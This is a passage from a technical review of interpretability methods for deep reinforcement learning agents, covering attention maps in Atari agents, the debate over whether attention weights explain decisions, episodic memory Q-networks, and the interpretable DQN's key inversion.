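Nikulin and colleagues made a smaller change, inserting an attention module between the convolutional and fully connected layers of the standard network and training it with PPO. The module computes one positive number for each cell in the convolutional grid and multiplies the cell's features by it. The grid keeps its layout, and the numbers do not have to sum to one, so many cells can have high values at once. When they forced the numbers to sum to one, the average score fell from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2,440 to 1,161 in Seaquest.

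They called this network Sparse. A second version, Dense, uses convolutions with smaller windows, which give sharper maps, but it fits into memory only if it sums the features over the grid after attention. The table shows average scores over five trained agents per game.

| Network | Beam Rider | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,949 | 618 | 3,808 | 4,874 | 1,920 | 3,867 |
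| Sparse | 6,634 | 624 | 5,094 | 5,421 | 2,440 | 9,359 |
| Dense | 866 | 532 | 2,114 | 4,977 | 1,368 | 1,549 |

Sparse matched or outperformed the standard network. Its large lead in Space Invaders is unreliable because the standard deviation, 13,230, exceeds the mean. Dense scored much lower in several games. Summing explains at least part of this drop, since adding it to Sparse halved the Beam Rider score.

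In Breakout, a good player opens a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around above them. Dense focused on the end of the tunnel as soon as it was complete, and Nikulin and colleagues inferred that it had learned that shooting through the tunnel is a good strategy. Sparse kept its attention on the damaged area even after the ball had moved away. The researchers speculated that it had no concept of a tunnel and aimed where it had already hit. An experimenter could tell these strategies apart by removing the same number of bricks in two places, leaving a complete tunnel in one and a dead end in the other. An agent that understands tunnels should prefer the complete one.

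### How much of the screen a highlighted cell covers

In the standard three-layer network, each cell of the 7 by 7 grid depends on a window of 36 by 36 pixels, and neighbouring windows start eight pixels apart. Researchers often display an attention map by stretching the grid over the frame. The central cell then appears as a highlighted square of 12 by 12 pixels, from pixel 36 to pixel 47 in each direction, but its window runs from 24 to 59 and has nine times the area. A ghost at pixel 28 is outside the highlight but inside the window. If the ghost moves, the cell's features change and the action may change too, even if every attention weight stays the same.

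The highlight is also in the wrong place near the edges. The top-left cell's window is centred 12 pixels to the right of and 12 pixels below the square that represents it. Nikulin and colleagues avoided this error by drawing each cell's whole window, but this makes the Sparse maps very coarse.

Mott and colleagues' agent has windows of the same size within a single frame. But its convolutional LSTM mixes each cell's state with its neighbours' at every step, so information can spread another eight pixels each time. After ten steps, a cell may hold traces of objects 80 pixels beyond its window. Setting dim cells to zero doesn't test for this, because the information from elsewhere is already in the bright cells.

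In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) designed a network to remove the overlap. Its first convolutions move by the full width of their filters, so their windows tile the screen. Two fully connected layers score each cell, a softmax turns the scores into a single mask, and the network multiplies the features by that mask. It then applies ordinary overlapping convolutions, which the researchers kept because they make learning more efficient.

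They built this into Rainbow, an improved DQN, and trained it on 57 games. They report two averages of human-normalised score, 944% and 157%, against 922% and 140% for the baseline. A version with overlapping windows before the mask reached 955% and 146%. They label the larger figure in each pair the median, probably by mistake, since a few games with huge scores usually pull the mean far above the median. Judging by these scores, separate windows reduced performance little or not at all.

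Pham and Cangelosi judged by eye that the masks were sharp and well placed in all 57 games, whereas the maps of Mott and colleagues were often beside the objects. They also object that several heads are inconsistent across games, because the player's character appears under head 3 in Space Invaders but head 1 in Riverraid. This objection is weak for agents trained separately on each game, since nothing ties a head's number to a role. Several heads can even be more informative than one mask. When Mott and colleagues blurred parts of a Ms. Pac-Man frame, the regions that affected the policy matched one head and those that affected the value estimate matched another, whereas a single mask combines the two.

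Separate windows show which part of the screen a cell's features come from, but the cell's weight still depends on the whole screen, because the softmax divides by a total over all cells. An enemy that attracts attention in one corner lowers the weight of every other cell. The masks also may not reflect the policy. Pham and Cangelosi report clear masks regardless of how well the agent scored. When they ran an agent trained on one game in another, the masks still fell on objects, which they took as evidence that the masks are reliable in unfamiliar states. But a mask that picked out conspicuous objects regardless of what the agent was doing would give the same result.

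### Whether attention weights explain a decision

Researchers who study language models have debated this question at length. In the earlier example of dot-product attention, weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on the values 10, 0 and −10 produced an output of about 5.75. Weights of 0.575, 0.425 and 0 produce the same output, although the middle item gets much more weight. If such different weights lead to the same decision, it is unclear why the original ones should count as the explanation.

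Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found this problem in networks that classify text by weighting its words. They shuffled the attention weights of trained networks and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. Such weights were easy to find. The original weights were also often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

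Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about gradients but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention may offer one valid explanation even if others exist. They then proposed tests of their own:

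- They fixed all weights to be equal and retrained. On two news datasets, accuracy (measured by the F1 score) hardly changed, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They concluded that attention can't explain a decision if the network doesn't need it.
- They gave a simple network, which saw each word in isolation, the weights learned by the full network. On a task of predicting diabetes from hospital notes, it scored 0.753, against 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights.
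- They trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different weights. These weights differed less from the originals than those of Jain and Wallace, and they lowered the simple network's diabetes score to 0.503.

Two other studies qualify these conclusions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found that larger weights only roughly indicate which inputs matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the adversarial training on question answering and logical inference and did not obtain different weights. Alternative weights may therefore be easiest to find in tasks with few possible outputs.

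Game agents share the features that cause this problem in text networks. They choose among at most 18 actions, so many different weightings of a frame will leave the choice unchanged. Their cells also contain information from neighbouring cells, just as word vectors contain information from neighbouring words.

The test with equal attention weights applies well to these agents, and it casts doubt on the attention in Nikulin and colleagues' network. The attention module can output the same constant for every cell, which makes the network little more than the standard one. Since the standard network scores about as well in several games, good scores don't show that the agent relies on its attention. There is better evidence that Mott and colleagues' agents rely on theirs, because they did much worse in six of seven games when the queries were constant. A researcher could test a particular agent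 by equalising its attention weights on recorded frames and counting how often its action changes.

### Comparisons with human gaze

Nikulin and colleagues compared their maps with Atari-HEAD, a dataset of 44 hours of human play with eye-tracking. One of their measures, normalised scanpath saliency, is the average brightness of the map at the points where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean, so zero is chance level. No network was best overall. Dense scored 1.385 in Breakout but −0.230 in Space Invaders, where the other networks scored between 1.569 and 1.899. In Ms. Pac-Man, the non-recurrent version of Sorokin and colleagues' design matched human gaze better than Sparse did (0.881 against 0.631) but played worse (3,111 points against 5,421).

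Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues to make saliency maps for PPO agents without attention layers. They trained a separate network to predict where an expert would look, to compare agent and human maps even on frames no human player had reached. Across six games, the average correlation between the two maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. During training, this similarity correlated with the game score at 0.813 on average.

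More than half of the final agreement with human gaze existed before training. Guo and colleagues note that untrained networks respond to conspicuous features of the image, which people also look at. The link between agreement and score is only a correlation, since training improves both.

Human gaze is an imperfect standard because people remember things they aren't looking at, such as how many lives they have left. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the Breakout agents' maps were brightest on the number of lives, which people rarely look at. This reduced the maps' agreement with human gaze, although people may take the number into account as much as the agents do.

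Guo and colleagues also compared the agents' attention with people's in two kinds of difficult frame. Just before the agent lost a life, agreement fell in Montezuma's Revenge but rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. They inferred that the first agent had not attended to the relevant objects, while the other two had attended to them but chosen the wrong action. In late-game frames that the agents had never reached, agreement fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, possibly because of new objects. It rose in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where familiar objects were faster and more numerous. These late-game frames are out of sample, but comparing the agent's map with the human one doesn't show whether either predicts the agent's actions. Guo and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing the hypotheses by changing the game state.

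*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which accurately describes the model. Agreement with human gaze is evidence of plausibility. In Breakout, a person and an agent may both watch the ball, but the person works out where it will land while the agent responds to a few familiar ball positions. Their attention maps would match even though they would act differently once the ball took an unfamiliar path.

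### Agents that see only ten patches

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, restricted the information available to the agent much more severely. They worked outside Atari, on CarRacing, where a car follows randomly generated tracks seen from above, and DoomTakeCover, where the player dodges fireballs in a three-dimensional room. Their agent cuts each frame into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. For each patch, a softmax distributes a total weight of one across all the patches, and the agent keeps the ten patches that receive the most weight overall. The controller, an LSTM with 16 units, receives only the coordinates of those ten patches, not their contents.

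Backpropagation can't pass through this selection, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of the parameters and moves towards the ones that score best. Their agent has 3,667 parameters, compared with 445,955 for the PPO agent they tested it against. It averaged 914 points in CarRacing, compared with 865 for PPO, and 1,125 in DoomTakeCover, compared with 1,092 for the best earlier agent in their comparison. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaced the square patches with segmented regions of the image and reports a CarRacing score of 910.39. That is significantly better than patches scored in its own comparison, but no better than Tang and colleagues' 914.

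This design supports a stronger claim than a soft attention map does. If a change to the screen leaves the ten coordinates unchanged, the controller receives the same input and, with the same memory, must take the same action. But all 529 patches help determine which ten the agent keeps, so a change anywhere on the screen can still affect the selection.

Tang and colleagues tested trained agents in six altered environments without retraining them. In CarRacing, they shifted the colours of the road and grass, added black bars at the sides of the screen, or placed a red blob near the car. In DoomTakeCover, they raised the walls, changed the floor texture, or added a blue blob with text. They chose changes that didn't hide anything the agent needed. They report that their agents generalised to these environments while conventional methods failed.

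This is evidence of robust play and fits the explanation that the agents ignore irrelevant parts of the screen. A direct test would compare the selected patches and the actions before and after each change, since an agent can keep its score while attending to a blob. The maps also suggest changes that might be harder for the agents to handle. In CarRacing, most of the selected patches lay on the left side of the road, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the car always driving anticlockwise. If the agent relies on that regularity, it should do much worse on a mirrored track. In DoomTakeCover, the agent also attended to the portrait in the panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the portrait served as a fixed point for judging the distance of fireballs. If so, moving it should make the agent dodge at the wrong moment.

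## Training a Q-network that reads its values from a key-value memory

Attention can also read from a memory instead of the screen. If the stored values are expected returns, the agent's Q-values come from a table that a researcher can inspect. Researchers first used such memories to make agents learn faster. Annasamy and Sycara then adapted the idea to make an agent easier to explain.

### Neural episodic control

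A DQN needs more than 200 hours of play to reach scores that a person reaches in two, according to Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*. They blame small weight updates, the rarity of rewards and the slow backward spread of value. Their agent keeps the DQN's convolutional layers but reads its Q-values from a separate memory for each action. At every step it does the following:

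- The network turns the frame into an embedding h.
- In each action's memory, the agent finds the 50 stored keys nearest to h.
- It gives each of these keys h_i a score of 1 / (‖h − h_i‖² + 0.001), and divides the scores by their total to get weights.
- The Q-value of the action is the weighted sum of the values stored with those keys.
- After acting, the agent adds h to the memory of the action it took. The new value is the discounted reward over the next 100 steps plus the discounted best Q-value at the end of them.

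Suppose a memory held only two neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 4, with values of 10 and 2. Their weights would be about 0.8 and 0.2, giving a Q-value of 8.4. If the agent meets the same key again, it moves the stored value towards the new estimate in one large step, so a lucky discovery can change its behaviour almost at once. Each memory holds up to 500,000 entries. When it is full, the agent overwrites the entry that was least recently used as a neighbour.

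An earlier agent, in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), also averaged the values of the nearest stored states. But it kept the best return obtained from each state, so a stored value could never fall, which makes the method unsuited to games with an element of chance. Pritzel and colleagues ran it with a random projection of the image as its embedding. They point out that distances in such an embedding can't single out the few pixels that determine the right action, whereas neural episodic control learns its embedding from reward.

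Across 57 Atari games, the Q-network with a key-value memory had a median score of 54.6% of human level after 10 million frames, compared with 15.7% for a DQN. Its lead had narrowed by 40 million frames, when the medians were 83.3% and 52.7%. By then, a DQN that replays its more informative steps more often had overtaken both, with a median of 89.0%.

This memory could explain a Q-value locally by listing the 50 past situations behind it and the weight of each. It does not summarize the policy. In Ms. Pac-Man, the memories for the nine actions can hold a total of 4.5 million entries. Training also adjusts the stored keys and the convolutional layers, so an old key may no longer match the embedding of the frame that produced it.

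### Twenty learned keys per action

Annasamy and Sycara replaced the growing record of experience with a small table of fixed size. The standard convolutional layers and a fully connected layer produce an embedding h of 256 numbers. Each action a has 20 keys, which are also vectors of 256 numbers. The keys start out random, and the network learns them by gradient descent along with its other weights. Each key has a value v_i, drawn at random from (−25, 25) before training and then left unchanged. All actions share the same 20 values. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so its memory has 180 keys.

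The network computes the Q-value of an action by dot-product attention over that action's keys, using the embedding as the query. This gives Q(s, a) = Σ_i w_i v_i, where w_i is the softmax weight of key i and v_i is the value paired with it.

Suppose an action has only three keys, with values −20, 0 and 20, and their dot products with the embedding are 0, 1 and 3. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, so the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The Q-value is 0.04 × (−20) + 0.11 × 0 + 0.84 × 20, or about 16. An ordinary DQN would output only the 16, but here a reader can also see that 84% of the weight is on a return of 20 and 4% is on a return of −20.

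Because the values never change, each key keeps the same label, such as "move right and expect a return of 25". Annasamy and Sycara describe the keys as something like cluster centres, each representing the states in which the agent expects that return from that action. To support this, they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The states form distinct clusters with the keys among them, while the embeddings of a DQN variant are harder to separate.

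The comparison with cluster centres is imperfect because a cluster centre should match the states closest to it, whereas a dot product also grows with the length of the key. If the embedding is (1, 0), a key identical to it scores 1, but a key at (3, 3) scores 3 and takes 88% of the weight. Neural episodic control doesn't have this problem because it scores keys by distance.

Despite the word "memory", the interpretable DQN's architecture is similar to that of distributional DQN, an earlier network that predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of returns. Both end in a softmax over such returns for each action. Annasamy and Sycara argue that distributional DQN's fully connected layers make it almost impossible to find a vector that stands for a given action and return. But each output of its last layer has a row of weights that works much like a key. The interpretable DQN adds a decoder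 that operates in the same 256-dimensional space as the keys, so a researcher can pass a key through it and obtain an image.

### What the four losses prevent

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = 1.0 · L_Bellman + 1.0 · L_distributional + 0.05 · L_reconstruction + 0.01 · L_diversity.

The weights don't rank the losses by influence, because each loss has its own scale.

The Bellman loss is the same as in any DQN. It ties the forecasts to the game's rewards, but it constrains only the weighted average of the values. Weights of (0, 1, 0) on the values −20, 0 and 20 give a Q-value of 0, and so do weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5). The first set describes a guaranteed return of 0 and the second an equal chance of −20 or 20, but the Bellman loss is the same for both.

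The distributional loss treats the weights as probabilities of the 20 returns and compares them with a target distribution from the next state. To build the target, the network takes the weights of the best next action, multiplies each value by γ and adds the reward. The shifted values rarely match the fixed ones, so a projection divides each weight between the neighbouring fixed values. For example, if the next state has all its weight on 0 and the reward is 1, the shifted return is 1. This lies between the fixed values 0 and 20, so 0 receives 0.95 of the weight and 20 receives 0.05. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the current weights. The printed formula leaves out the logarithm, presumably by mistake, since minimising the loss without it would put all the weight on the target's most probable return.

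The reconstruction loss makes the embedding keep enough of the image for a decoder to recover it. The decoder, a fully connected layer followed by layers that reverse the convolutions, has to rebuild 28,224 numbers from 256. The loss is half the squared difference between the decoder's output and the real frames, and it counts every pixel equally. A misplaced maze wall therefore adds far more to the loss than a missing pellet, although the pellet may matter more to the next move.

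The diversity loss stops the network from using only a few of its keys, which can happen early in training because the network learns the keys and the attention to them at the same time. Each update uses a batch of 32 states, whose attention weights form a matrix A with one row per state and one column per key. The loss is ‖AAᵀ − I‖², where each entry of AAᵀ is the dot product of two states' weight vectors and I is the identity matrix. If the squared norm is the usual sum of squared entries, the loss is zero only if every state puts all its weight on one key and no two states share a key.

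This is impossible with 32 states and 20 keys, because at most 20 vectors can be mutually orthogonal in 20 dimensions. At least 12 of the 32 eigenvalues of AAᵀ are zero, and each of these adds at least 1 to the loss, so the loss can't fall below 12. If every state put all its weight on a single key, the lowest possible loss would be 24, with two states on each of 12 keys and one state on each of the other 8.

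Annasamy and Sycara say that attention should ideally peak at exactly one key. When states outnumber keys, their loss doesn't always favour this. With three states and two keys, putting each state's weight on a single key gives a loss of at least 2. If two of the states have all their weight on different keys and the third state's weight is split evenly between the two keys, the loss is 1.25. This may be one reason the trained network spreads its attention over a few keys.

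The diversity loss also conflicts with the other losses. Two states with the same prospects should have the same weights, but the diversity loss pushes their weights apart when they are in the same batch. Its low coefficient limits this effect but may not remove it. In Pong, Annasamy and Sycara show a state in which the agent assigns very high probability to a return of −25 from moving left. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so no return can be lower than −21, and the weights in that state are not accurate probabilities, whatever the cause.

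### Values that the memory cannot represent

Each Q-value is a weighted average of values between −25 and 25, so it can't fall outside that range. Unlike Mnih and colleagues, Annasamy and Sycara did not clip rewards to 1 and −1. A pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 10 points, so three eaten in quick succession already exceed 25. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards without reporting it, many of the agent's targets must have been above 25. The key for 25 would then represent any value of 25 or more, whether it came from ordinary pellet-eating or from capturing a ghost.

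It is also unclear whether the values were drawn at random or evenly spaced. The keys the paper illustrates have values of 25, 3, −11 and −25. Random draws would be unlikely to include both ends of the range, but 20 evenly spaced values, truncated to whole numbers, would include all four. Even spacing would be a sensible choice, because random draws can leave wide gaps between the returns the network can represent.

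### Exploration by uncertainty

Instead of sometimes acting at random, the interpretable DQN explores by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each Q-value and taking the action with the largest total:

a = argmax over a of [Q(s, a) + 0.01 · U(s, a)].

U is meant to be the standard deviation of the returns under the attention weights. As Annasamy and Sycara printed it, U = √(Q² − Σ_i w_i v_i²), which has the sign of the variance reversed. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so this would be the root of a negative number unless all the weight fell on one value. The correct formula is

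U(s, a) = √(Σ_i w_i v_i² − Q²).

In the example with weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, the average of the squared values is about 354 and the squared Q-value is about 257, so the variance is about 97 and the standard deviation about 9.9. The bonus is a hundredth of the standard deviation, which raises the total from 16.0 to 16.1.

The standard deviation of values between −25 and 25 is at most 25, so the bonus is at most 0.25 and can only change the choice between actions whose values differ by less than that. Such near-ties are common in Atari games, where a single move often makes little difference, so the bonus could still affect many choices. But Annasamy and Sycara tried factors of 0.1 and 0.001 in place of 0.01 and found no significant effect on the scores, so it is unclear how much of the agent's exploration depends on its uncertainty.

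The standard deviation also combines randomness in the returns with the agent's lack of knowledge. If an action leads to −20 or 20 with equal probability, its standard deviation remains 20 however often the agent tries it, and the bonus never shrinks. The fixed values also add spread. In the earlier example, projecting a guaranteed return of 1 onto 0 and 20 produces a standard deviation of 4.4. The standard deviation can also be too low, because nothing forces the network to spread its weights in a state it has never seen. When Annasamy and Sycara later altered the game, the agent was highly confident in a situation that it handled badly.

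### Scores on eight games

The researchers compared the agent with double DQN, a variant that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values. The table also gives Pritzel and colleagues' scores for neural episodic control and the published scores of double DQN after much longer training.

| Game | Double DQN, 10 million frames | Interpretable DQN, 10 million | Neural episodic control, 10 million | Double DQN, 200 million |
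|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,533 | 2,381 | 3,461 | 3,748 |
| Freeway | 22.5 | 28.8 | 13.5 | 33.3 |
| Frostbite | 754 | 3,968 | 2,747 | 1,683 |
| Gravitar | 280 | 517 | 1,257 | 412 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,251 | 6,132 | 4,143 | 2,711 |
| Q*bert | 10,227 | 19,138 | 7,419 | 15,089 |
| Space Invaders | 563 | 979 | 1,016 | 2,526 |
| Venture | 71 | 985 | 0 | 98 |

The interpretable DQN beat double DQN in all eight games after the same number of training frames, and in five of them it also beat a double DQN trained on 20 times as many. These results show that it plays well enough to be worth explaining, which was all Annasamy and Sycara set out to show. They say they did not attempt an exhaustive comparison.

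The table is weaker evidence that the memory itself improves play. The two agents compared at 10 million frames explored in different ways, and researchers class seven of the eight games as hard to explore. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same exploration rule. The treatment of rewards may also have helped in some games, since Pritzel and colleagues found that agents trained without reward clipping had an advantage in Alien, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. The interpretable DQN could have gained only part of this advantage because of its ceiling of 25.

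The averages cover only three random seeds per game, and the researchers used each run's best result, which makes scores that fluctuate during training look better. The comparison with neural episodic control is even less reliable because those figures come from a different group's experiments. Measuring training in frames also favors the interpretable DQN, whose four losses make it take roughly twice as long to train as double DQN. These are training scores, so they don't show how the agent plays in situations it hasn't seen.

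### Clearer images against better play

Annasamy and Sycara tested other loss weights on Ms. Pac-Man, averaging over three trials and leaving the diversity weight at 0.01.

| Change to the standard weights | Score | Reconstructed images |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6,132 | usable |
| reconstruction 0.05 → 0.5 | 3,245 | clearer |
| reconstruction 0.05 → 5 | 3,013 | clearer |
| Bellman and distributional 1 → 10 | 5,267 | poor, sometimes without the game's objects |
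| distributional 1 → 10 | 4,916 | not described |
| Bellman 1 → 10 | 4,054 | not described |

Making reconstruction ten times as important gave clearer images but roughly halved the score. A further tenfold increase lowered it only slightly more. The score probably fell because the embedding has only 256 numbers, and those used to redraw the maze can't be used to tell good moves from bad ones.

However, the agent trained with the least relative weight on reconstruction learned quickly but finished with a lower score and worse images. Both of its value losses were multiplied by ten, which has almost the same effect as dividing the other two weights by ten because the optimiser, Adam, is largely insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. Giving reconstruction some weight may help the network learn useful features, although differences of this size between averages of three trials could also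 be noise.

Each row of the table is a separately trained network. The clear images come from agents that score around 3,000 and may play quite differently from the agent that scores 6,132, so they can't show what the better agent has learned.

One alternative is to train the policy without a reconstruction loss and fit a decoder to the finished network. Annasamy and Sycara cite earlier work that inverted the features of image classifiers in this way. Fitting the decoder later would not affect the agent's score, and anything missing from the images might show what the network had discarded. But the images would probably be worse, and a poor image could be due to the decoder as easily as the embedding.

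### Later agents with memories

Most later work on episodic memory has had aims other than explanation. *Learning From Failures* (2026) describes episodic control as a way to learn from fewer samples and traces such agents from games to robotics. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) stores each state with the best action found so far and its return, and usually retrieves a single neighbour. The researchers chose this to avoid misleading matches, but one past case is also easier to read than 50. *MemWM* (2026) uses almost the same lookup as the interpretable DQN, with learned keys, dot products and a softmax, to help a model plan over long horizons. Its slots contain learned vectors instead of returns, so a reader can't easily interpret a large weight on a slot.

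A few designs do let people inspect the memory. The agent in *Semantic HELM* (2023) records past events in words and passes them to a language model, so a developer can check whether it has stored a crucial piece of information. This helps developers find faults in games where the agent can't see everything at once, but it doesn't show that the policy uses what the memory contains. *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026) compresses experience into one memory per action and retrieves the three most similar observations for a given state. In a small grid world with a locked door, the successful agents retrieved coherent neighbours, while an unsuccessful one retrieved weaker matches. The method hasn't yet been extended to agents that act from images.

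Other researchers have replaced abstract keys with real examples. A Prototype-Wrapper Network makes a trained agent choose actions by comparing the current state with a few reference states, called prototypes, which a person normally has to pick. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, automated this choice. They run the trained agent and record its embeddings and actions. A small network then learns one representative vector per action, pulling together states in which the agent acted alike and pushing the others apart. They replace each vector with the nearest recorded state and train the wrapper with these prototypes fixed. In preliminary experiments on standard simulated tasks, this wrapper matched those with hand-picked prototypes and remained competitive with the original agents.

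These prototypes avoid the main difficulty with learned keys, because each is a state that the agent visited and so needs no decoder. But there is only one per action, so in Ms. Pac-Man a single frame would have to represent every reason for moving right, whether to eat a pellet or to escape a ghost. The interpretable DQN has 20 keys for the same action, although they differ by expected return and not by reason.

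Learning the prototypes along with the task seems to reduce performance, as reconstruction did in Ms. Pac-Man. Vamshi and Yang report that an earlier wrapper that did so performed noticeably worse than the agents it was meant to explain, so they separated the two stages. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023), prototypes designed with human experience also led to better control than learned ones.

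*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether a person can interpret learned entries. A codebook is a list of learned vectors, called codes. The network replaces each part of its internal description of the screen with the most similar code, much like a key lookup in which one key gets all the weight. The agent had 512 codes and played Crafter, a survival game. For each code, Eaton and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find the image regions that had led the network to select it, cut those regions out, and measured how similar they were using a separate image classifier.

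A handful of codes consistently picked out grass, water, stone or the numbers in the inventory, but most were barely more consistent than regions chosen at random. Grad-CAM may be partly responsible, since 90% of its maps were completely blank and the researchers had to discard them. They also suggest that, regardless of the measuring method, no code has to represent one kind of object, because every code draws on the whole image and training only requires the codes to reconstruct it jointly. Similarly, the interpretable DQN's embedding comes from a fully connected layer that covers the whole screen, and none of its four losses requires a key to stand for a ghost, a pellet or the relation between them.

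## Turning memory keys into images to explain the whole policy

Researchers were already trying to explain the whole policy of a DQN before any of these networks had keys to decode. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) mapped the embeddings of ordinary DQNs, grouped the points into clusters and interpreted the clusters as skills.

### Maps of a DQN's embeddings

They let a trained agent play and recorded its last hidden layer, a vector of 512 numbers, in 120,000 states. They reduced each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then used t-SNE to place the states on a map.

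t-SNE tries to give each point the same neighbours on the map as in the original space. It first computes how strongly point i counts point j as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k≠i exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²).

The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts σ_i to match. It then averages the two directional affinities between each pair of points to get one affinity per pair. On the map, the affinity of two points is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²). The algorithm moves the map points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities as far as it can.

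Zahavy and colleagues coloured the map by facts taken from the emulator, such as the ball's position, and looked at the frames in each cluster. In Breakout, the agent entered a group of three clusters while digging a tunnel on the left and stayed there until the tunnel was complete. The researchers interpreted this group as a skill with a definite beginning and end. Another cluster contained states in which an emulator bug had let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, as it did other tunnel states, which suggests that the embedding reflects what is about to happen as well as how the screen looks.

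In Seaquest, the clusters differed by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had picked up a diver, and one group corresponded to refuelling. In Pac-Man, they differed by the player's location and the number of pellets left. The agent also collected the four bonus pellets in a fixed order and at very specific times. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that it had learned a location-based policy. The regular route doesn't show that location determines the action, because Atari games vary so little from one run to the next that even an agent that responded sensibly to every pellet and ghost would follow much the same route each time.

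They also automated the analysis with an algorithm that divides the states into 15 to 25 clusters, using the map coordinates and the estimated value, and counts how often the agent moves from one cluster to another. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better than the chosen model. This test is easy to pass, because the scoring rewards clusters that hold similar states and that the agent rarely leaves, and random clusters have neither property.

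A more demanding test used 100 games to build the model and 60 others to check it. The model flagged games in which the agent's movements between clusters resembled those of its worst games. The average score of the unflagged games was 36% higher than the average of all 60 in Breakout, 20% higher in Seaquest and 4.7% higher in Pac-Man. The model could therefore predict something about the scores of games it was not built on. However, it did not predict actions, and the same agent played all the games in the usual way.

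The clusters may be less distinct than they look. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Suppose the squared distance between two points is 1 if they belong to the same group and 9 if they don't, so points in different groups are three times as far apart. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109. Points in different groups are now only 4% farther apart than points in the same group, but t-SNE draws the same map.

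Such data can need almost as many dimensions as there are points. Zahavy and colleagues' data had only 50 dimensions for 120,000 points, so their clusters are unlikely to be an illusion of this extreme kind. But the map can't show how well separated the clusters are.

t-SNE also positions only the points in its input and gives no rule for placing new ones. A cluster labelled "digging the tunnel" therefore makes no prediction about an unfamiliar Breakout screen until a researcher adds a way of assigning that screen to a cluster.

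### Decoding a key

Inverting keys is more direct in the interpretable DQN, because each key already belongs to one action and one return. In Annasamy and Sycara's method, called key inversion, the researcher chooses an action and a return, such as "right" and 25, and passes the key for that pair through the decoder. The resulting image is a global explanation because it does not depend on the current frame.

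For Ms. Pac-Man, they decoded the keys for a return of 25 and found yellow blobs at many places in the maze, arranged differently for each action. They hypothesised that the blobs are Ms. Pac-Man and that the network has memorised positions. In Space Invaders, the images seemed to show particular combinations of ship and alien positions from training. The images for Pong and Q*bert were mostly noisy.

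The hypothesis for the key that pairs "right" with 25 is that the agent moves right and expects a return of 25 whenever Ms. Pac-Man is at one of the marked positions. This is meant to hold for any such state, so the ghosts and pellets should make no difference. An experimenter could test this by leaving Ms. Pac-Man where she is and rearranging everything else. Elsewhere, Annasamy and Sycara weaken the claim by allowing that the agent may also have memorised the positions of ghosts and other objects. That version is harder to refute because a ghost in an unfamiliar place could then explain any change of action.

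The researchers show several frames in which Ms. Pac-Man stands on a blob and the agent takes the corresponding action. These frames illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it, because the researchers picked them for agreeing with it.

The blobs may also have a more benign explanation. Suppose the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent Ms. Pac-Man at two different positions, and moving right has a value of 25 in both. A key at (3, 3) has a dot product of 3 with each embedding, so it matches both states equally, and its decoded image would probably show her in both places. An agent that moved right whenever there were pellets to the right would do so at many positions, so its key could produce the same picture. The image shows where the agent tends to be when it expects 25 from moving right, but not why it moves right.

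A missing object is not informative either, since leaving out a pellet barely affects the reconstruction loss even if the policy depends on it.

Annasamy and Sycara found further evidence for the hypothesis by combining four training frames in which the agent chose different actions, keeping the brightest value of each pixel. The resulting frame showed Ms. Pac-Man in four places at once. The network's attention was strongly peaked for all four actions, and the gradient map for each action highlighted nearly the same region as in the original frame. They inferred that the keys respond separately to particular regions of the board rather than to the relations between them.

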